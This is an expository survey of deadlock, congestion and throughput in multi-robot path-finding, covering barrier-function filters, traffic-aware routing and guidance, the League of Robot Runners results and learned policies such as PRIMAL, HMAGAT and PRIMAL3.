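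dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The robots may therefore approach each other, but only more and more slowly as D gets close to Dₛ. Each robot has a preferred velocity that points straight at its goal, and in each instant the filter replaces it with the closest velocity that satisfies the condition.

Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always deadlock under this filter if they and their goals lie on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. At first both drive at their preferred velocities. Then the filter begins to restrain one of them, and later the other as well. From then on, each approaches at the speed

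γ(D² − Dₛ²) / 4D.

With γ = 1 per second and Dₛ = 1 metre, each robot moves at 38 centimetres per second when they are 2 metres apart, 5 centimetres per second at 1.1 metres and half a centimetre per second at 1.01 metres. They stop one safety distance apart, short of their goals. They never turn aside, because both the preferred velocity and the filter's correction lie along the line between them.

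Once both filters are active, a robot with a strong drive towards its goal moves exactly as fast as one with a weak drive, because the formula includes neither the strength of that drive nor the distance to the goal. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Why Does Symmetry Cause Deadlocks?*, conclude that skewing the geometry can help, but differences between the robots do not.

In such a deadlock, the pull of a robot's goal exactly cancels the push from the neighbours at distance Dₛ. Three robots with identical settings that start at the corners of a triangle and head for the opposite sides provably reach this kind of deadlock. When Grover and colleagues ran the filter on three small physical robots, the robots deadlocked and someone had to intervene by hand.

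It is less clear how often this happens by accident. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), Grover, Liu and Sycara prove that the deadlocked states of two robots form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen state has zero probability of being deadlocked. A random nudge therefore frees the robots, but the filter may lead them back. In their experiments with two wheeled robots, deadlock needed such exact alignment that the researchers could not easily produce it, so they started the robots in a simulated deadlock.

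That is less reassuring for a warehouse than for an empty hall, because the walls of a narrow aisle line the robots up every time they meet. Larger groups have many more ways to get stuck. Treating each robot as distinct, Grover and colleagues count one deadlocked arrangement for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for N robots is ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, which gives almost two million for ten robots.

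For two or three robots, Grover and colleagues propose detecting the deadlock, rotating the group on the spot with the distances between robots fixed until they have swapped sides, and then letting each robot drive to its goal. They prove that this works if the goals are further apart than the safety distance and the robots' controllers do not overshoot. All the robots make the same circling move, so they don't have to choose a leader. The move requires more room than a narrow aisle has. They left groups of four or more for later work.

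*Neuro-Symbolic Deadlock Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems* presents a method that also acts only after a deadlock has formed, and guarantees that no further lasting deadlock occurs after the first repair. The paper argues that methods for predicting deadlocks miss some and can create new ones by intervening.

Filters of other designs have the same weakness. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) tested a controller for robots that exchange no messages. The controller's collision avoidance had no visible flaws, but the robots occasionally deadlocked in both examples. The paper attributes the deadlocks to symmetry and obstacle shapes, although one example used random starting positions to make symmetry less likely.

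### Controllers that aim at safety and progress

When symmetry causes the blocking, a central controller can remove it by treating the robots differently from the start. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) does this for robots whose straight corridors cross in one place. Each robot has a weight towards every other robot that sets how readily it yields. If robot 1's weight towards robot 2 is smaller than robot 2's weight towards robot 1, robot 1 accelerates less and robot 2 tends to go first. The paper gives conditions on the weights under which the robots can never all stand still before at least one has passed the crossing. This holds for any number of robots, but one computer has to collect all their positions and speeds and choose all their accelerations.

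Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, create the difference between the robots locally, through their speeds. Consider two robots of length l, each at distance d from the point where their paths cross. The first has to travel d + l to get clear of the point by the time the second has travelled d and arrives there. If they start at equal speeds, one must therefore become faster than the other by a factor of

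1 + l/d.

At a distance of one robot length, the robots' speeds must differ by a factor of 2, but at ten lengths a factor of 1.1 is enough, so robots that react early need to change their speed very little. LivePoint estimates the risk of a deadlock from the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. If the angle is small, it changes their speeds until one is at least twice the other.

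Their second theorem states that a suitable change of speed always exists and is unique, but it assumes the robots' speeds already differ. If the speeds are equal, there are two equally good solutions, and the robots would be back at the original tie. The simulation also has a built-in tie-breaker, because robot 1 always updates before robot 2. Robot 2 is the one that slows down more.

Chen and Chandra simulated two flying robots at a doorway and at an intersection, with 50 runs each. LivePoint succeeded in all 100 runs, and every method they compared it with failed in all 100. A neural network shared by both robots led to a collision in every run. One barrier-function method collided in all 50 doorway runs and deadlocked in all 50 intersection runs. Such uniform results suggest that the 50 runs were close to repeats of one symmetrical encounter. They are good evidence that symmetry makes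 these methods fail, but a poor guide to how often robots would fail in varied traffic.

The most ambitious proof so far comes from Sinhmar and colleagues, who call their method neuromorphic decision dynamics. Their controller amplifies whatever small difference exists between the robots, rather than making them different in advance. It has no trained network and needs no communication or preset priorities.

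Each robot keeps to its planned path and changes only its speed. From the positions and velocities of its neighbours, it predicts when each of them will enter and leave the stretch where their paths come too close. If two robots would be there at the same time, they are in conflict. The robot adds up the evidence from all its conflicts into one number, h, which is positive if it is likely to arrive first and negative if it is likely to arrive later. Urgent conflicts count for more. A second number, z, represents its current decision, with positive values for speeding up and negative ones for slowing down. It changes according to

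τ dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(uh),

where τ sets how fast the robot decides, ρ how fast an old decision fades, and u how strongly it responds to the evidence. The value of u itself rises as z moves away from zero in either direction.

The robots' movements feed back into their decisions. A robot with a slight lead speeds up, which increases its lead and therefore its h, which makes it speed up further. Its rival slows down for the same reason. In a perfect tie, h and z are both zero and all robots keep their speed, a state that Sinhmar and colleagues call collective indecision. While a conflict is mild, the group stays undecided because decisions fade faster than this feedback can build them up. Once the conflict becomes urgent, the feedback is stronger and indecision becomes unstable, so even a tiny difference in arrival times grows into a clear order of passage. Because z fades gradually and the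 evidence keeps renewing it, the robots keep to that order until they are through, rather than dithering.

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots always keep the required distance and that each group settles on an order without any circular waiting. They also prove that all conflicts clear in finite time, which excludes both deadlock and livelock. The same settings work for any finite number of robots, but the proof needs several conditions:

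- Every robot cooperates and runs this controller.
- Changes of speed alone can resolve every conflict, and no two robots meet head-on.
- Each robot sees far enough to react in time, and has a limited number of neighbours in view.
- Errors, delays and stopping distances stay within known limits, and a robot that goes first can keep up a minimum speed.
- Some small asymmetry exists to start the process.
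- The number of conflicts is finite.

Sensor noise or slight differences between motors are enough to create the asymmetry. The last condition is harder to meet in lifelong work. If new robots keep arriving at a crossing, the theorem does not rule out one robot waiting forever.

Sinhmar and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 32 car-like robots in 250 runs, and every robot reached its goal without coming too close to another. With only 250 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. LivePoint did best among the older methods, but its success rate fell as the groups grew.

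They also ran six small wheeled robots in a laboratory. In two trials of the same encounter, each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 centimetres, but one robot went first in the first trial and last in the second. This is consistent with tiny differences deciding the order. However, the robots got their positions from a motion-capture system in the room rather than from their own sensors.

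The condition on head-on meetings follows from the geometry. If two paths cross at an angle α, the contested stretch extends d/sin α on either side of the crossing point, where d is the required distance. This is d at a right angle, 2d at 30 degrees, and more than 11d at 5 degrees. The stretch grows without limit as the paths approach a single line, where no change of speed can get one robot past the other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two robots in the one-lane corridor. Sinhmar and colleagues leave such cases to a path planner, which has to find another route for one of the robots.

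## How individually sensible routes produce congestion

A fleet can resolve every conflict between robots and still deliver far less than it should if too many robots choose the same route. Plain PIBT, for example, ranks a robot's moves without accounting for how busy each cell is. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* reports simulations of PIBT with 1,000 robots on a 64-by-64 grid with scattered obstacles. The robots bunched near the middle and kept stopping there, because each was taking a short route to its goal and short routes between random points tend to cross the middle.

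### Selfish routing

The economist Arthur Pigou illustrated this problem in 1920 with two roads between the same two towns, and his example also works for robots. Suppose 100 robots have to cross a warehouse. A wide outer route always takes 100 seconds. A short central aisle takes each robot as many seconds as there are robots using it. A robot that minimizes its own travel time picks the aisle, because even with all the others in it, the aisle takes no longer than the outer route. All 100 robots therefore take the aisle, and each spends 100 seconds. If 50 of them took the outer route instead, those 50 would still need 100 seconds, but the other 50 would need only 50 seconds, for an average of 75.

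In the usual notation the total traffic is 1, the outer route costs 1, and the aisle costs x when a share x of the traffic uses it. The average cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Selfish choices give x = 1 and an average cost of 1, which is 4/3 of the best possible.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that this is the worst case when delays are linear, meaning that the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. On any such network, selfish drivers who have settled into their routes spend on average at most 4/3 of the best possible average time. Steeper delays can make the ratio larger. If the aisle takes time x¹⁰, so that it stays fast until nearly everyone is in it, the best average is about 0.28, while the selfish average is still 1.

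The waste arises because a robot entering the aisle counts its own delay, x, but not the delay it causes the others, which also adds up to x. If it counted both, the total would be 2x, and robots would stop choosing the aisle once x reached 1/2. Several of the remedies below work roughly this way.

Adding a road can even make every trip slower, as Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose two routes connect the same start and destination. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. Traffic splits evenly, so each trip takes 1.5 hours. Now add a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both of the x-hour stretches and skip the other two. Everyone takes it, and each trip takes 2 hours. No driver can save time by switching back. A new cross-aisle in a warehouse could have the same effect.

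Robots differ from selfish drivers in two ways. Robots with one owner can share one objective, so the operator can send half of them round the outside. Without that instruction, robots that choose routes by distance alone may do worse than selfish drivers. If the outer route took only 60 seconds, drivers would move to it until both routes took 60, while robots that ignore traffic would all spend 100 seconds in the aisle. The bound of 4/3 doesn't apply to these robots, because it assumes that travellers respond to delays.

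Robots also take up space, unlike the traffic in Pigou's model. There, extra traffic slows the aisle, but everything that enters still comes out at the far end. A stopped robot continues to occupy its cell, and the queue behind it can extend back across a crossing and block robots that don't need the aisle. When that happens, adding robots can reduce the number of deliveries.

### Throughput against fleet size

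Suppose n robots make trips that would take L steps on an empty floor, and the traffic lets them keep a share v of their full speed. Throughput is then

n · v / L.

Adding one robot to a fleet of 100 makes the fleet 1% larger, so it raises throughput only if it slows the robots by less than about 1%. If speed fell linearly from its maximum on an empty floor to zero on a full one, throughput would peak with half the cells occupied. On real layouts, the peak depends on the floor plan and the planner.

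In the lifelong simulations of the League of Robot Runners competition, a robot can turn by 90 degrees, move forward one cell or wait in each step. If the planner misses its deadline, the whole fleet stands still for that step (Chan, Chen and colleagues, *The League of Robot Runners*). *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WPPL, the planner that won the 2023 competition overall. WPPL runs PIBT several steps ahead to get a first plan, then spends the remaining time picking small groups of robots and replanning their paths around the others.

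The tests used 100 to 800 robots on a 32-by-32 map with 819 free cells. The table gives throughput in goals per step. The last column shows the results with hand-made traffic guidance added, which the next part explains.

| Robots | Cells occupied | PIBT | WPPL | WPPL with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 2.21 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| 200 | 24% | 2.55 | 5.69 | 5.72 |
| 400 | 49% | 1.58 | 4.79 | 7.04 |
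| 600 | 73% | 1.81 | 2.44 | 5.26 |
| 800 | 98% | 1.34 | 1.04 | 1.47 |

Under WPPL without guidance, 800 robots reach a third as many goals per step as 100 do. The average time a robot takes to reach a goal, calculated by dividing the number of robots by the throughput, rises from 31 steps to 769. Some of the decline may come from run length, since the largest fleet ran for 2,000 steps and the smallest for 500, which gave congestion more time to build up in the largest fleet.

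Throughput can peak at a much lower density. On a map from a computer game with 43,151 free cells, Jiang and colleagues got the highest throughput with 2,500 robots, which fill about 6% of the floor. The competition required 4,000, so they gave 1,500 robots no work and the lowest priority, so that the others could push them aside. When all 4,000 worked, throughput was 47% lower.

Better short-term plans can make congestion worse. In a simulated warehouse with 8,000 robots and no guidance, PIBT reached 10.37 goals per step and WPPL only 5.89, although WPPL starts from PIBT's plan and improves it. Jiang and colleagues blame the way WPPL scores plans. It scores the actions within its planning window and then assumes that each robot will drive straight to its goal as if the floor were empty, so a plan that sends all the robots quickly into the middle of the warehouse scores well. Turning makes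 the problem worse. When robots could move in any direction without turning, WPPL reached nearly three times as many goals as PIBT in the same warehouse.

### Routes that take traffic into account

The most direct remedy is to account for expected traffic when planning routes. Zhe Chen, Harabor and colleagues did this for lifelong MAPF in 2024. *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as planning a guide path for each robot, with penalties for busy cells and for driving against the flow. The method then replans the paths repeatedly, aiming for a state in which no robot could save time by switching paths. PIBT chooses the robots' actual moves, favoring those along the guide paths.

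A *guidance graph*, which Yulun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts traffic rules into the map by giving a weight to every wait and every move between adjacent cells. All robots share these weights and prefer routes with a low total weight. If eastward moves have low weights in one lane and westward moves have low weights in the next, robots mostly form one-way streams. Unlike a strict one-way rule, the weights still let a robot back out against the flow when it has to.

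Zhang and colleagues search for good costs automatically by running many simulations. That took too much computing for the largest League maps, so Jiang and colleagues set the costs there by hand, starting from lanes of alternating direction and adjusting them wherever robots waited most. WPPL's throughput rose from 5.89 to 31.34 goals per step in the warehouse with 8,000 robots, and from 10.19 to 39.34 in a parcel-sorting centre with 10,000. The guidance slightly hurt performance with 100 robots on the small map, probably because detours take time and there was little congestion to avoid.

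Congestion mitigation path planning, which Kato, Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments*, propose, treats crossing traffic as the main problem. The method divides the floor into areas and plans only the order in which each robot passes through them, without any timing. If fₑ robots enter an area v by the connection e, the area's congestion cost is

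C(v) = ∏ₑ (fₑ + 1) − 1,

where the product runs over all connections into v. Twenty robots that enter from one side cost 20. If ten come from each of two sides, the cost is 11 · 11 − 1 = 120, and with five from each of four sides it is 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295. The planner looks for routes with a low total cost. When it plans for one robot, it charges that robot for the whole increase in congestion along its way, including the part that falls on others, much like the corrected price in Pigou's aisle.

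In lifelong simulations with PIBT handling the individual moves, this raised throughput by 58.1% in a warehouse with 1,500 robots and by 15.7% on a map with scattered obstacles and 1,900 robots. The routes also helped robots moving in continuous space with the collision-avoidance method ORCA. After 60 seconds, 99.0% of 400 robots had arrived, compared with 83.9% without the routes. Throughput fell slightly on one game map, where single-lane bottlenecks leave no way round and the detours only made trips longer. The 2024 method of Chen and colleagues also lost throughput on that map.

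Shen and colleagues build their traffic map while the planner is searching. Their method runs LaCAM*, the version of LaCAM that keeps improving its solution, and records each move that PIBT makes and each better-ranked move that another robot blocks. Every record adds one to the cost of that move, and a wait adds one to the cost of every move out of the cell. The method rescales the costs to between 0 and 10 and restarts the search with distances measured on the new map. On eight benchmark maps with up to 2,000 robots and 30 seconds of computing, it generally found better solutions than LaCAM* with fixed guide paths, especially on crowded maps. Computing the guide paths of Chen and colleagues took 15 of the 30 seconds before the search began. These were one-shot problems, so the results don't show how much the map would add to lifelong throughput.

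Guidance can also cover only the next few steps. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* gives each robot a short path, typically 20 steps long, that balances progress against avoiding collisions with the other robots' short paths. In a warehouse with 10,000 robots, a version with eight-step paths planned each step within a second and reached about 30% more goals than PIBT. In another large warehouse, with corridors one cell wide, the guide paths of Chen and colleagues worked particularly well by comparison. The paper suggests this is because a short window can't cover a long corridor.

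### STEAM: new maps for a trained policy

All these methods guide conventional planners. *STEAM* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots with a learned policy. Many such policies take as input a *cost-to-go map*, which gives the cost of the lowest-cost route from each nearby cell to the robot's goal. The system normally computes this map once, as if the robot were alone on the floor. STEAM changes the map during the journey without modifying the trained network.

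Every five steps, STEAM traces each robot's lowest-cost route and lists every case in which two robots would be in the same cell at the same time.

1. It puts a large temporary penalty on the contested cell and recomputes both routes.
2. If at least one robot can avoid the cell, it picks the robot with the shorter detour.
3. It raises the cost of the cell on that robot's map only, by an amount that grows with the square of the detour. If the detour takes two extra steps and the increase is simply the square, the cell costs four more, so going round becomes cheaper.
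4. It recomputes that robot's cost-to-go map and passes the new values to the policy.

If neither robot can avoid the cell, as in a corridor with no alternative, a different map would not help, so STEAM tries to separate the robots in time. It selects the smallest group that includes at least one robot from each such pair, then lowers the policy's scores for those robots' moves towards the contested cell, with a larger reduction when the meeting is closer. The score for waiting doesn't change, so the selected robots tend to hold back.

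A third correction deals with crowding. For each cell a robot might enter next, STEAM counts the neighbouring robots that would get closer to their own goals by moving there. The more there are, the lower STEAM scores the move.

Feng and colleagues tested STEAM on two learned policies, PRIMAL2 and MAPF-GPT, with 128 runs per setting. In crowded mazes, STEAM raised PRIMAL2's success rate from 53% to 75% with 128 robots and from 19% to 34% with 160. In a warehouse with 192 robots, it raised the success rate from 86% to 99% and cut the average makespan from 214 to 187 steps, but computing time per step for the whole fleet rose by about a fifth, to 557 milliseconds. For MAPF-GPT, Feng and colleagues report gains in success rate of up to 60%. The larger of two MAPF-GPT versions came close to a perfect score in a warehouse, a type of map not included in its training.

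With STEAM, PRIMAL2's robots also earned less of the reward their policy was trained to maximize. In the warehouse with 192 robots, the reward fell from 561 to 473, even though more runs succeeded and the runs finished sooner. Feng and colleagues explain that the reward penalizes waiting, which STEAM sometimes encourages. Training had therefore taught each robot to avoid some waits that help the fleet.

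STEAM does not guarantee progress. Feng and colleagues do not report testing the three corrections separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### What the League showed about central planners

By 2023, congestion was a harder problem for central planners than computing moves for very large fleets. PIBT could plan for 10,000 robots in a quarter of a second. WPPL's team used guidance in eight of the ten competition instances and took some robots out of service in three. For 800 robots on the small map, the team's best entry was ordinary PIBT with automatically optimized guidance, which reached only 81% of the highest throughput any team achieved.

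The next season drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. In the combined track, entrants also decided which robot took which task. Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, reran the top two entries on a 32-by-32 map with 819 free cells. The better of the two completed 2.98 tasks per step with 400 robots, 2.61 with 700 and 1.58 with 800. (One task can include several stops, so these figures aren't comparable with the table above.)

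In the same study, AI coding agents wrote a new planner in 42 hours, using about $700 of computing. It beat both entries at every fleet size, by 35% with 800 robots. An early version, built on standard PIBT, had completed only 54 tasks in 2,000 steps with that fleet. Making waiting robots turn towards their next move in advance raised this to about 2,400, and later changes raised it to more than 4,000. But the finished planner still completed more tasks per step with 400 robots (3.31) than with 800 (2.13), so an operator with 800 robots on that floor would get more done by removing half of them.

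In a second project, Eder and colleagues simulated a real warehouse of the automation company Knapp with 65 robots and required the coding agents to write a central planner that provably completes every goal under stated assumptions. The first version moved the robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Later versions let robots move simultaneously as long as the whole fleet could still return to an arrangement that guaranteed progress. They also stopped sending robots on long detours around lanes that were about to clear. The final version completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for Knapp's own system, which engineers had tuned for that warehouse.

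The League figures are for robots that always move on time. Chen writes that the 2026 competition adds random delays, so planners must also handle robots that don't move when they should.

### Which remedies need information about the whole fleet

Engineers need information about the fleet only while designing a guidance graph. Each robot can then store the finished costs in its map and use them without contacting the others. STEAM's results show that trained policies can work with altered cost-to-go maps, so a fixed guidance graph could probably steer a learned policy in the same way. However, a fixed graph can't adapt if the day's orders send robots to a different part of the building. Kato and colleagues tried an even simpler rule, in which a robot's row and column determine the directions it prefers. This rule also needs no information about other robots, but it improved PIBT's throughput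 only marginally.

Capping the number of working robots requires only a count, although finding the right cap takes trials or simulations of the whole fleet. STEAM's correction for crowds needs the cost-to-go maps of the neighbours in view. Local guidance could work with the short paths of nearby robots, but the published version computes every path centrally.

The other methods need data from every robot while the fleet is running. Chen and colleagues' guide paths, Shen and colleagues' traffic map and STEAM's first two corrections all depend on where every robot is and where it is going. A fleet using full STEAM therefore needs a central source of traffic information, even though a local policy still chooses its moves. Kato and colleagues' method needs less detail because its routes name only areas and contain no timing. If the connection failed, robots that avoid collisions by themselves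 could follow their last routes for a while, though the routes would gradually stop matching the traffic.

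## Simulation tests of learned path-finding policies

STEAM steers an already trained policy. Without steering, such a policy's performance on a crowded floor depends largely on its training, and nearly all the evidence on this comes from simulation.

### How a policy learns

In *reinforcement learning*, simulated robots try moves and receive a numerical reward after each step. Training makes moves more likely if they led to a higher total reward. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a reward loses 5% of its value for each step before it arrives.

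In *imitation learning*, a central planner solves thousands of practice problems, and the network learns to predict the planner's moves from what each robot could observe at the time. If the network gives the planner's move a probability q, its error is −log q, which is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

A robot rewarded for its own arrival may learn to get in the way of others, while one trained to imitate a good planner gets little practice at escaping jams because the planner rarely gets into them. Researchers can partly correct this lack of practice by running the learned policy, having the planner solve the cases where the policy fails, and adding those solutions to the training examples.

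The usual test places robots and goals at random on new maps and runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, often 256 or 512. Most of the studies below ran 100 to 200 cases per setting. With 200 cases and a true success rate of 90%, chance can shift the measured rate by about four percentage points either way.

### PRIMAL and the penalty for blocking

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning. Each robot observed the 10-by-10 block of cells around it, plus the direction and distance of its goal. The robots learned by trial and error in about half of the training episodes. In the rest, they imitated ODrM*, a central planner that plans for each robot separately and plans jointly only for robots whose paths collide.

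A robot lost 0.3 points for each move, 0.5 for each wait away from its goal and 2 for a collision. Resting at its goal carried no penalty, and the robots gained 20 points when all were at their goals at once. In an earlier version of the method, robots had learned to drive to their goals as fast as possible and never leave, even if this blocked another robot from its goal and delayed the end of the episode.

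Discounting may help to explain this. A robot that steps aside and comes back loses about 0.6 points almost at once, while a bonus t steps away is worth only 20 · 0.95ᵗ. When the end of the episode is more than about 70 steps away, the discounted bonus is smaller than that loss. Giving nearby robots a joint reward made no noticeable difference.

Sartoretti and colleagues deducted 2 points whenever a robot stayed on its goal while blocking another. A robot counted as blocking if removing it from the map shortened the other robot's shortest path by more than ten steps. They also made small, cluttered worlds more common in training so that robots met more often. Leaving out any one of the penalty, imitation learning or the cluttered worlds led to a worse policy. During training, robots could not return to the cell they had just left, because otherwise they tended to learn to oscillate.

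In an empty world of 160 by 160 cells, PRIMAL had a near-perfect success rate with up to 1,024 robots, while the central planners performed poorly with more than about a hundred. In a small world full of obstacles, PRIMAL began to perform poorly with more than eight robots, whereas ODrM* could handle up to 64. Even when PRIMAL failed, many robots usually reached their goals quickly and only a few did not reach them.

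### PRIMAL2 and rules for corridors

*PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to lifelong path-finding on floors with many one-lane corridors. It used two traffic rules chosen in advance. A robot should not enter a corridor while another is coming towards it, and should not turn back inside a corridor unless there is a deadlock.

Rewards alone did not teach these rules well, so Damani and colleagues trained the network directly to recognize moves that break them. They also gave each robot a map that marks a corridor entrance if a robot inside is heading for it. Without it, two robots entering a long corridor from opposite ends would usually lack this information. By the end of training, more than 99.5% of the robots' chosen moves were valid. The rules made almost no difference with up to 64 robots, but with 128 or more they raised throughput by over 10%.

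On a standard warehouse map with 128 to 512 robots, PRIMAL2 reached 1.49 goals per step, compared with 0.74 for PRIMAL and 1.95 for a central planner that repeatedly planned a few steps ahead. With 1,024 robots or more, the central planner exceeded its limit of 60 seconds per plan, while PRIMAL2 reached 3.36 goals per step.

In one-shot tests, Damani and colleagues also counted how often at least 95% of the robots arrived. This rate stayed nearly constant as the fleet grew, while the ordinary success rate fell steadily. They often found a few robots stuck in loops. Robots in these tests disappeared when they reached their goals, so terminal deadlocks could not form behind parked robots. PRIMAL2's success rates are therefore not comparable with those from tests where robots stay on the floor after arriving.

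### MAPF-GPT and HMAGAT

Later researchers relied more on imitation, since modern planners can produce examples with little computation. In *Pairwise is Not Enough*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) compare several of these policies with their own, HMAGAT. The strongest of the other policies was MAPF-GPT, a network built like a GPT language model. Its largest version has 85 million parameters, and its training set contained 3.75 million problems. HMAGAT has about one million parameters and was trained on 21,000 problems. Both were trained to imitate LaCAM3, an improved version of LaCAM.

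Jain and colleagues created the training problems with POGEMA, a software platform and benchmark for multi-agent path finding, and used its scoring rule for total travel time, which counts a robot that never arrives as if it had arrived at the last step. If the limit is 512 steps, a robot in a permanent deadlock adds only 512 to the total, so a policy's average travel time can look acceptable even when it leaves robots stuck. Readers need to check the success rate as well.

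HMAGAT's main new feature concerns how robots weigh one another's messages. In many networks, a robot gives each neighbour j a score aⱼ, and that neighbour's message receives the share

exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

of its attention, where the sum runs over all neighbours. Every extra neighbour adds to the sum, so a crowd of irrelevant robots leaves less attention for the one that matters. HMAGAT instead groups neighbours by area, combines the messages within each group, and then divides attention among the groups.

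Jain and colleagues constructed an example in which one robot had to attend mainly to one neighbour, then added four robots that were not in its way. In the first layer of an ordinary network, that neighbour's share of the attention fell from 19% to 14%, but with grouping it rose from 49% to 56%.

The benefit was greatest on crowded floors. In a small warehouse where 128 robots filled about 60% of the free cells, HMAGAT solved 89.1% of cases and the largest MAPF-GPT model solved 4%. Both used a PIBT shield. Without the shield, the same MAPF-GPT model solved only 2.3% of cases with 128 robots on an easier map. MAPF-GPT did better than HMAGAT on some maps, including one with rooms and dense obstacles. LaCAM3 solved every case in the study.

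### How HMAGAT fails

Jain and colleagues examined HMAGAT's failures on that room map, where it solved about 61% of cases with 128 robots. At the end of a failed run, 97.3% of the robots were at their goals on average, leaving three or four stranded. Of these, 46.4% were in a livelock, 3.4% were in a deadlock and 50.2% had run out of time.

Jain and colleagues counted a robot as deadlocked if it had stayed in the same place for its last five actions, and as livelocked if it had gone back and forth at least three times before the time limit. All the livelocks they identified were between two cells. They counted every other failure as running out of time, so this group may include robots in longer loops as well as robots that only needed more steps.

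The low share of deadlocks makes sense because HMAGAT samples its moves from the network's probabilities. Randomness can break a tie, but it doesn't stop robots from later undoing each other's moves.

About 90% of the stranded robots had reached their goals earlier in the run and then had to move away. PIBT has the same problem when used alone, so the shield may contribute to HMAGAT's livelocks. Jain and colleagues suggest detecting the loops and making the robots' choices more random, or sending a robot straight towards its goal, but they did not test this.

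### PRIMAL3

The newest policy in the PRIMAL line dates from August 2026. He, Duhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMAL3*, concentrate on bottlenecks and dead ends, where hesitation is most costly. In each step, their system does the following:

1. It calculates every robot's shortest path to its goal, ignoring the other robots.
2. It looks for places where two paths overlap. If the robots would pass in the same direction, it records that one follows the other. Otherwise it records a conflict.
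3. Each robot picks its most important conflict partner and its most important partner to follow, and exchanges messages with them. It keeps each partner until their paths no longer overlap.
4. The network proposes a move and a priority for each robot, and PIBT turns these into one collision-free joint move.

A conflict k steps ahead on a robot's path has the weight 0.9ᵏ, so a conflict ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. When He and colleagues replaced 0.9 with zero, which leaves only conflicts at the robot's current position, the success rate in mazes with 64 robots fell to between 60.5% and 68.0%. With most other values it was between 87% and 91%. This agrees with the long-corridor example, where robots that detect each other too late have no good move left.

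Each robot also receives seven facts about its situation, such as whether it is in a dead end and how many others it would cut off by parking at its goal. PIBT's priorities now carry over between steps. PIBT shields often reset them at every step and do not record which robots have waited longest, so the same robot can have to give way repeatedly.

Training starts with reinforcement learning alone. Later, LaCAM3 chooses the move for any robot that is too uncertain, and the network learns to imitate that move. A robot is too uncertain when the entropy of its five move probabilities, −Σ p ln p, exceeds 0.464, the value when one move has a probability of 90% and each of the other four 2.5%. He and colleagues want robots to commit to a choice at a bottleneck, because a robot that keeps drawing from several equally likely moves tends to dither.

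The paper describes the policy as decentralized, and LaCAM3 is not used after training. However, the system still compares all the robots' paths and needs a full map of the floor, so a fleet using it would need a central computer or long-range communication.

The tests used 200 cases per setting and a limit of 512 steps. On random maps of 32 by 32 cells, PRIMAL3's success rate fell gradually from 1.00 with 50 robots to 0.92 with 300. In mazes of the same size, the rate was 0.935 with 64 robots but only about 0.5 with 128, although almost every robot still reached its goal. With 256 robots in a maze, HMAGAT did better than PRIMAL3, but all the learned policies had low success rates.

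He and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system in mazes with 64 robots. The success rate was 88.0% with ordinary PIBT, 77.0% with reinforcement learning alone, 48.0% when robots also exchanged no messages, and 23.5% when they also lacked the seven facts. The full system's 93.5% may slightly overstate its performance, because He and colleagues chose the best of 121 combinations of weights for conflicts and for following.

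PRIMAL3 also ran on eight physical robots on a 10-by-10 grid, and then on eight physical and 92 simulated robots together on a 32-by-32 grid. A separate controller drove the physical robots from cell to cell. Both demonstrations succeeded, which shows that the policy can run on real machines but not how often it would fail.

### How small risks add up in a large fleet

He and colleagues compared PRIMAL3 with HMAGAT on much larger random maps, where robots always filled a quarter of the free cells. HMAGAT's success rate fell from 83.5% with 1,000 robots to 25.0% with 10,000. A short calculation suggests that this drop is not a sign of a breakdown in large fleets.

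Suppose each of N robots fails with a small probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them arrive is

S = (1 − p)ᴺ, so p ≈ −ln(S) / N.

For HMAGAT with 1,000 robots, −ln(0.835) is 0.18, and dividing by 1,000 gives a failure risk of 1.8 in 10,000 per robot. With 10,000 robots, the risk per robot is slightly lower, at 1.4 in 10,000, but ten times as many robots could fail.

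| Policy and map | Robots | Success rate | Implied risk per 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT, large random map | 1,000 | 83.5% | 1.8 |
| HMAGAT, large random map | 10,000 | 25.0% | 1.4 |
| PRIMAL3, large random map | 10,000 | 95.0% | 0.05 |
| PRIMAL3, 32-by-32 random map | 300 | 92% | 2.8 |
| PRIMAL3, 32-by-32 maze | 64 | 93.5% | 10.5 |
| PRIMAL3, 32-by-32 maze | 128 | about 50% | 54 |

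PRIMAL3's risk with 10,000 robots is about five in a million, 1/27 of HMAGAT's. This figure applies only to that kind of floor. In a maze with 128 robots, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Doubling the number of robots from 64 to 128 in a maze of fixed size makes the risk per robot five times as high. The risk is nearly constant only when the floor grows with the fleet, so that crowding stays the same.

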